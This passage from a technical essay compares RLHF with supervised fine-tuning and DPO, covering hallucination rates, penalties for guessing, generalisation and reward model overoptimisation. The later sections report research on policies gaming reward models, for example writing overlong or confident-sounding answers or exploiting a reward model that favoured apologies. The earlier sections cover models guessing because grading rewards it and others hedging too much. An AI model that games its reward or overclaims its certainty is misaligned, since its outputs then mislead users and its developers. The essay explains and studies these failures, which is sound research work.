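InstructGPT's supervised models made things up less often than its RLHF models, which is awkward for the case for RLHF. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, gives invention rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues put InstructGPT's rate at 21%, which makes the gap larger.

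Another reader replied that these figures combine three model sizes, and that SFT did better only at 175 billion parameters, by a small margin. The paper confirms that the figures are combined, and shows the rates by size only in an appendix chart. But a small margin at one size is hard to reconcile with the overall gap of 9.4 points in the totals OpenAI published. If SFT had no advantage at the two smaller sizes and each size had equal weight, the gap at the largest size would have to be at least 28 points. Even if nearly all the ratings came from the largest models, it would have to be more than 9 points.

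A better reply is that these ratings don't test Schulman's argument, because they come from tasks such as summarising, in which the response should use only information in the supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues tested answers from memory with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead people and models to repeat popular misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of answers that automated judges rated both true and informative. The final InstructGPT recipe mixes ordinary pretraining updates into PPO to limit the loss of earlier abilities.

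| Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 26.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 18.6 | 25.3 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

InstructGPT's lead over SFT is 2 points for the smallest model and 42 for the largest, so size clearly matters, but in the opposite direction from the one the reply suggests. Even this test is indirect, because a popular misconception is not the same as a gap in the model's knowledge.

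The researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. When the prompt also included worked examples, the largest SFT model's answers were true 85% of the time but both true and informative only 21% of the time, presumably because it declined most questions. The PPO model's answers were true 94% of the time and both true and informative 59% of the time. So the SFT model could abstain on request, but the PPO model stayed truthful while giving informative answers far more often.

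### Rewards that teach guessing

Schulman's argument also assumes a reward that scores invented answers below abstentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests of language models give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". On such a test, guessing someone's birthday at random scores better on average than abstaining, even though the guess is right only about once in 365 attempts. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave partial credit.

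Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining first causes models to invent answers, and that this grading helps the habit persist. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the pretraining text, they expect the pretrained model to invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. Their argument about grading concerns benchmarks, and they don't measure how such grading affects a training run. But the arithmetic is the same if a developer uses the score as a reward.

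Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $c$. A policy whose answer has a probability $p$ of being correct gains on average by answering if

$$p-(1-p)\,c>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess that has some chance of being right raises the expected reward. With a penalty of $c=1$, the policy should answer when its answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. That threshold rises to 75% with $c=3$ and 90% with $c=9$.

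Suppose the policy writes five responses to a hard question, of which one is right, three are wrong and one is "I don't know". If the right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average reward is 0.2, and the abstention has an advantage of −0.2, the same as each wrong answer. If wrong answers get −1 instead, the average is −0.4. The right answer then has an advantage of 1.4, the abstention 0.4 and each wrong answer −0.6, so the update makes abstaining more likely.

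This only works if the policy sometimes writes "I don't know", because otherwise there is no abstention to reward. Goldberg suggests using some supervised training first to get the model to abstain occasionally. Goldberg also recommends a reward much like the one above, but warns that it is hard to get right and that a model may learn to abstain too often.

In RLHF, $c$ follows from the raters' choices. If raters prefer a right answer to an abstention 88% of the time, and an abstention to a wrong answer 73% of the time, the right answer's Bradley–Terry score is 2 above the abstention's and the wrong answer's is 1 below it. This is equivalent to $c=0.5$, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model is more than 33% confident. If raters can't recognise errors, a confident wrong answer scores as well as a right one, and guessing always has the higher expected score.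 The reward model that scored 270 electors above an admission of ignorance had this kind of fault.

Human feedback can also make a model hedge too much. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT did so partly because OpenAI had told its labellers to reward humility. When they asked the model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

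Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt. For a model to answer only when its confidence is above $t$, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$, the formula above solved for $c$. The model can then adjust its caution to the stated threshold, whereas no single degree of caution suits every test when the penalty is hidden.

A model can know a lot and still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately from accuracy, using a test introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at the time, 39%, but guessed on 81% and 64% of the questions they didn't answer correctly. Deducting 1 point per error would give GPT-5 a score of about −10 out of 100 and Grok 4 about 0. Claude 4.5 Haiku was less accurate but guessed less often. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis attributed part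 of that Google model's gain on the firm's overall index to fewer such guesses.

These comparisons don't isolate the training method, because the models also differ in size, data and rewards, and their developers don't publish enough to separate the causes. Test scoring has at least begun to change. Since October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has given accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its overall index and not guessing a weight of 5%. If a model answers half the questions correctly, a quarter wrongly and leaves the rest unanswered, an extra guess raises its index score only if the guess is more than about 67% likely to be right.

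### Learning a rule or memorising it

Goldberg's essay doesn't discuss what happens when the task changes, which has since become a prominent argument for reinforcement learning. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on one set of rules and tested them on another. They began with SFT on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, then continued with either PPO or more SFT, using equal computation for each. A program checked each answer and returned a reward and a description of any error, and the model could then try again.

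In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, it had to follow directions through a city. It chose among compass directions such as "northeast" during training, but had to use terms such as "slightly left" in the test. Each task had one version with written descriptions and one with images. The table gives the percentage of card problems solved and of individual navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed rules.

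| Task | After initial SFT | After PPO | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The 1.3% is so low that the model probably kept answering in compass directions, which the new rules don't accept, rather than forgetting how to navigate. That would still be a serious failure to follow the new instructions. The pattern also held when the rules stayed the same and the images changed. After the model trained on routes in New York, its success rate on routes in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with PPO and fell to 11.1% with more SFT.

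In these experiments, reinforcement learning failed whenever it started directly from the pretrained model, without SFT, because the checking program could not score the model's rambling responses. PPO also could not fix a model that had already had too much SFT. The gains also depended on repeated attempts. On the text version of the card task, accuracy under the new rules rose by 6.0 points with ten attempts at each problem, but by only 0.5 points with one. Ordinary RLHF resembles the one-attempt case because it scores a single response, and its reward is less reliable than a checking program's.

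Later work mostly attributes SFT's weaker generalization to the examples rather than to SFT itself. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tests SFT on the same card game and on Sokoban. With more varied instructions in the training prompts, models trained by SFT could follow new instructions. Examples with written-out reasoning helped them with harder problems, such as five cards instead of four. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that SFT generalizes less well in models that work with images, but it also looks for the cause in the data and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples.

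*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that SFT can generalise better than reinforcement learning if its dataset carefully mixes several sources and the number of sampled responses matches what reinforcement learning would use. The paper credits the improvement partly to better coverage of rarely used solution methods. A dataset built from that many sampled responses is very different from the 13,000 or so prompts in InstructGPT's SFT dataset, so this result supports supervised training on sampled responses more than a return to examples written by hand.

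## Why fit a reward model before training the policy

A developer could skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this with one supervised loss, and in theory it leads to the same policy as RLHF. In experiments, however, RLHF usually produces the better model, and researchers disagree about why.

### Training the policy on comparisons

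Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the earlier formula for the optimal policy under the KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels:

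$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The formula no longer contains the reward and gives the probability of a human choice using only the optimal policy and the reference model. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and minimises the average of $-\log$ of this probability over the comparisons. This is the usual loss for a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward.

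We can check the algebra on the three summaries of the email, with $\beta=0.5$.

| Summary | Reference model | Optimal policy | Implicit reward | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There is a meeting | 0.6 | 0.072 | −1.057 | 0 |
| 2. There is a meeting on Tuesday | 0.3 | 0.268 | −0.057 | 1 |
| 3. There is a meeting on Tuesday in Room 4 | 0.1 | 0.660 | 0.943 | 2 |

The implicit rewards differ by 1, as the original rewards do. Each is lower than the original by $\beta\log Z = 1.057$, an offset that comparisons don't determine. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function consistent with Bradley–Terry has an implicit version that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt.

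Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the step depends on the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice, and without this weighting the model could degenerate. This probability is 0.5 at the start, when the policy is identical to the reference model. It falls to 0.12 once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 2, and would be 0.88 if the policy ranked the pair incorrectly by the same margin.

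DPO also needs no critic and no sampling during training. In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue, and it controlled sentiment better.

However, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that lowering the DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. Suppose the data only compare summaries 2 and 3, and raters prefer 3. The policy could cut summary 2 from 0.3 to 0.03 and summary 3 from 0.1 to 0.05, and give the rest of the probability to summary 1. The loss on a pair where the rater chose 3 falls from 0.69 to 0.37, because summary 2 lost a larger share of its probability than summary 3 did. But the average reward also falls, from 0.5 to 0.13. A policy trained on its own scored responses would soon have written summary 1 and received a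 low score for it.

### When every rater agrees

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object that the KL penalty stops working when preferences are nearly certain. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can only fit the data with an infinite gap between the scores of A and B. The optimal policy then gives B zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

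Real datasets contain many comparisons whose labels are unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, which makes every comparison look unanimous.

In theory, RLHF has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it never reaches the infinite scores that would fit the data best. If the reward gap between A and B stopped at 3, with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that writes each half the time, the optimal policy would still write B about 5% of the time. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit, although stopping training early can provide some of it.

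Their remedy begins with a more general objective. It maximises the average of some function $\Psi$ of the probability that a rater prefers the policy's response, minus the KL penalty. When Bradley–Terry holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to $\Psi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This function has no upper limit, and it values an increase from 98% to 99.3% as much as one from 50% to 73%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(p)=p$ instead, so it maximises the win rate itself, measured against the policy that wrote the data. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the loss for one comparison as

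$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}$$

The IPO loss grows if the policy overshoots a target of $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.5$ and a reference model that writes A and B equally often, the IPO policy writes A 73% of the time even if every rater prefers A. Azar and colleagues showed IPO's advantage over DPO on small bandit problems, not on language models.

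### Why the extra stage should not help

In the underfitting argument, a defect of the reward model is an advantage. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask what else the reward model could contribute. All its information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, so it can lose some of that information but cannot add any. As Panchenko noted, scoring new samples with it adds no human judgements either.

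They make the puzzle precise with two theorems. The first leaves out the reference model, and rewards the policy for its entropy, a measure of how random its output is, in place of the KL penalty. It assumes that the reward model can represent exactly the scoring functions of the form $\log\pi$, where $\pi$ is a policy the language model can represent. Fitting the reward model and training the policy directly then minimise the same loss over the same functions. The fitted reward is therefore $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training would have found. Reinforcement learning on this reward maximises

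$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y)\big]+H(\pi)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The maximum is at $\pi=\hat\pi$, so the second stage only recovers the policy that one stage would have given.

The second theorem restores the reference model, with $\beta=1$. It also assumes that the language model can represent the policy that minimises the loss over all possible policies, both with and without the reference model. The fitted reward is then $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the same cancellation gives the DPO policy again.

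Both results require perfect optimisation, and the proofs assume for simplicity that each optimum is unique. The results hold for any number of comparisons, no matter how few responses they cover. The assumption about matching functions is close to normal practice, since a reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model.

Swamy and colleagues prove something similar for written examples. The method SPIN treats a human-written response as preferred and the model's own sample as rejected. With a linear loss, the model's samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change it, so the method reduces to ordinary SFT.

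### The gap in practice

According to the theorems, the two routes should perform equally well, so Swamy and colleagues designed an experiment in which they differed as little as possible. They trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same SFT model and trained on the same set of roughly 93,000 comparisons.

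For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new comparison. The team then trained the policy on these comparisons with DPO, using the same settings and number of updates as in the offline version. (This is less "online" than PPO, because the team sampled only once, before training began.)

With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when the team trained on smaller fractions of the data. With 600 test posts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so a gap this size is unlikely to come from the choice of posts. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data. That policy improved on the training objective too, so the gain wasn't just a quirk of GPT-4o's judgments.

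*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports the same ordering. Iterative DPO, which fits a separate preference model and uses it to label new responses, consistently beat offline DPO. The separate model was also more accurate on generated responses than the one implicit in DPO. Repeated generation and labelling take a lot of compute, so the paper proposes an offline method intended to keep their benefits. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also says that online methods may often do better, but argues for further work on offline ones.

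### Other explanations

In 2024, several groups had already tried to explain the gap. Tang and colleagues ruled out a number of causes and concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves, because feedback is most useful on responses the policy is likely to write. Swamy and colleagues reply that the feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, and that one could in principle compute the best policy from that reward model without sampling. The samples therefore add no information. But a real program can't sum over every response, so sampling might still help it find a good policy.

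Song and colleagues blamed the way offline methods keep the policy near the reference model. PPO measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses, whereas DPO uses only the responses in its dataset. DPO can therefore move probability to responses that nobody compared, as in the example with summary 1. Song and colleagues proved that offline methods need data that cover more of the possible responses, and Xu and colleagues also found support for this view.

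Swamy and colleagues accept that poor coverage contributes to the gap, but they doubt that it explains all of it. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the gap, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. They add that the online and offline methods they compared used the same form of regularisation. That point is weaker, because the online preference data came from the policy itself, so it covered the responses the policy was likely to generate.

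Another possible explanation, from Xu and colleagues, is that offline training is a harder optimisation problem with more local optima to escape. But they compared DPO with PPO, and the gap persists when offline and online training both use DPO. Redundant samples may also save computation, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. If so, more samples should help, but adding the prompts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the online training set and barely changed the win rate.

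Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. The original comparisons involved summaries from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. An online round still improved the offline DPO policy, but online training from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. They find the second result unsurprising, since the reward model was just relabelling samples from the same source. That result is still a problem for any account that attributes the whole benefit to the reward model, and it fits Tang's view that the source of the samples matters.

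Tajwar and colleagues argued that online methods have an advantage when the highest-scoring responses lie outside the comparison data. This assumes that reward models score unfamiliar responses well. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) offers some support for that assumption. It found that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than a separate reward model in tests with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

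Swamy and colleagues found that a separate reward model predicted choices best even on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. The log-probabilities of a policy trained without a reference model came second, and DPO's implicit reward came last. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new samples. The reward model's advantage on unfamiliar responses may therefore follow from its advantage on familiar ones, which still needs an explanation.

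### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. For example, multiplying two large primes to check a factorisation is quick, but finding them from their product is hard. Similarly, a judge of summaries might need only a few rules, such as whether the main point is there and the facts are right. A policy has to generate each token so that the text can still become a summary that satisfies those rules.

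The gap only helps if a network can learn a simple rule from fewer examples than a complicated one, even when it is large enough to represent both. Much research suggests that large networks favour simple rules, though theories differ on why. If so, a limited set of comparisons is enough to find a simple reward model, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

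Another theorem states that direct training would give the same result as RLHF if one could restrict it to those policies, again under assumptions about what the models can represent. The only known practical way to impose this restriction is to fit the reward model first.

This is consistent with the equivalence theorems, in which each reward function corresponds to a policy, because the correspondence is much easier to compute in one direction than in the other. Getting the implicit reward from a policy requires taking logarithms, while getting the policy from a reward requires working out what every possible continuation would score. DPO's token scores are soft Q-values, which already include the value of all continuations, so learning them is as hard as learning the policy.

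Swamy and colleagues first checked that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many samples almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. They then tested two cases in which judging should be nearly as hard as writing.

In the first experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave very little to plan. Adding an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by only about 1%. In the second experiment, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular reference summary. A model would need to know the reference to score summaries this way, and if it knew the reference, it could simply write it. The online round gave no improvement, though a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy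 still had room to improve.

Both results match the predictions, but they could have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset covers them better, and a smaller gap would also follow from Song's account. With ROUGE-L, the reward model can't infer the reference summary of a post outside its training data, so its labels may be poor.

If online training kept its lead on a task where judging is as hard as writing, with the data and optimiser held equal, that would clearly refute this explanation. The lead should also disappear once there are enough comparisons to determine the right policy everywhere. It hasn't shrunk at the dataset sizes tested so far. Swamy and colleagues take this to mean that there are still far too few comparisons, which makes the prediction hard to test. A more testable prediction is that the lead should grow on tasks that need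 longer planning, such as extended conversations and work by agents.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) provide some theoretical support in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They construct a case in which the true reward is sparse, meaning that only a few of many possible features matter, and prove that RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO to learn an effective reward.

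They also study perfect optimisation when the models can't represent the true reward or the best policy. RLHF, DPO or online DPO can perform best, depending on which model has this limitation. When the reward model and policy match each other but neither can represent its target, online DPO can beat both of the others. The DPO derivation is vulnerable to this problem because, as Zeng and colleagues note, it takes the optimum over all possible policies, which a real network may not be able to represent.

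### Judging without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that implicit rewards often rank responses less accurately than separate reward models, but reject the idea that the difficulty of writing responses is the cause. They prove that a policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of writing a correct answer is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the policy could rank correct answers above incorrect ones every time and still write a correct one only about seven times in a billion.

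One experiment tested whether a model can recognize correct answers that it can't produce. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally believed to be hard to find. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained as an implicit reward model, could not write a single correct route, but it told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

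Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how much each model relies on exact wording. When a separate reward model learns from a comparison, it raises the scores of responses whose internal representations resemble that of the preferred response, even if they use different words. An implicit reward model learns by making particular tokens more likely, which leaves less probability for other tokens. Making "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer can make "Absolutely" less likely, although the two mean the same thing.

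Researchers trained separate and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed, then tested them on reworded responses. The separate models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. In more realistic tests on general chat, with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models also ranked paraphrased and translated responses more accurately. On mathematics and code, which neither kind had trained on, the implicit models did about as well or better.

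This removes one piece of support for Swamy's explanation, since the lower accuracy of implicit rewards need not come from the difficulty of writing. It doesn't settle how many comparisons a policy needs to learn to judge well, which is what that explanation is about. Sensitivity to wording could also explain the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L rewards exact words. It explains the result for two-word summaries less well, since two short summaries can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

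### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A policy learns slowly from a reward model that gives its responses nearly equal scores, even if the ranking is correct. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a minimum time for the policy to improve by a given amount. This minimum rises tenfold if the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses falls a thousandfold.

Suppose one reward model scores the three summaries 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and scores gibberish −2. It ranks everything correctly, but most of its range separates the summaries from gibberish, which the policy never writes. Another reward model scores the summaries 0, 2 and 1, so it ranks the last two in the wrong order. If the policy has one logit per summary and there is no KL penalty, training on the second reward model initially raises the true average reward about 140 times as fast, because it quickly makes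 the policy less likely to write summary 1.

The paper proves a more extreme version for simple policies of this kind, trained with exact gradients. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrong can raise it quickly.

To test this on a language model, the researchers used a strong public reward model in place of human preferences. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on several other rewards, all adjusted to the same overall scale. The table shows some of these rewards.

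| Reward | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The true reward with its differences compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward ranks every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. Across these runs, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, one of them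 built to have low variance.

High accuracy on standard test sets did not reliably show how well a reward model would train a policy when those tests used other models' responses. Reward models that did well on such tests but badly on the policy's own responses tended to train it poorly. The best reward model also varied from one language model to another, since a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's responses may give nearly equal scores to another's.

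Accuracy still matters. If a developer samples many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one without further training, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, because with an imperfect reward model the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall. Among four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy tested. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

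## What happens when the reward model is optimised too hard

Training raises the reward model's score, which is called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that this score is meant to measure. The two usually rise together early in training, but later the proxy may keep rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this stage overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops working once people make it their target.

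*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example of how this can happen with a reward that looks sound. The original model writes one of three responses, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, say a confident tone, that only the third response has. The rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. This reward does well on the model's ordinary output because it ranks the two common responses correctly and the third rarely appears.

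The table applies the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 3.90 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first the policy raises the reward by no longer producing the second response, which is a real improvement. After that, it can raise the reward further only by producing the third response more often.

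### Measuring the pressure

Optimisation pressure is how hard a procedure searches for high scores. Researchers usually measure it by the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference model, and often plot rewards against the square root of that divergence, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. If scores follow a normal distribution, raising their average by $\delta$ standard deviations requires a divergence of at least $\delta^2/2$ nats. A divergence of 2 nats therefore allows an increase of at most 2 standard deviations, and 8 nats allows at most 4.

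The simplest way to apply pressure needs no training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. To find the divergence, let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. For a single random response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so

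$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a divergence of 1.84 nats for $n=16$, 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n=60{,}000$. It assumes that no two responses tie, and with ties it gives an upper bound. For example, the email model writes summary A half the time and summary B the other half. If we sample two summaries and keep the better one, we get A 75% of the time. The actual divergence is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19.

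### A reward model in place of people

Finding the point where true quality starts to fall requires measuring it repeatedly during training, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small reward model, by PPO or by best-of-n, and scored the results with both the small model and the large one.

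In every case the true reward rose and then fell. With the starting policy's true reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The RL formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

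Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $\alpha-2\beta d=0$, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For RL, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0$, so

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta d^*$$

With made-up constants of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at $d=2$, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples, and the whole gain is gone by 16 nats. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the true reward under RL peaks at about 20 nats and loses its gain by about 148. In general, the true reward returns to its starting value at 4 times the peak's divergence for best-of-n and 7.4 times for RL.

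Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that the larger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence from the initial policy, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward.

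RL diverged far more from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same gain. Some changes to the policy during training increase divergence without affecting the reward, so divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached a somewhat higher peak.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In one set the team varied the penalty, and the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, just as ending training early would. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, but not the true reward. The team warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, developers can drop the penalty without losing protection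 against overoptimisation, provided they know when to stop training.

### Why true quality falls

Noise in the scores isn't enough to explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy then selects equally for high true reward and high noise, so if the proxy rises by 2, the true reward still rises by 1 on average.

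Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, the team had seen policies write very long answers when people wanted short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

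### Without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it may still be open to over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method that stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is large enough. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalty strengths each, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

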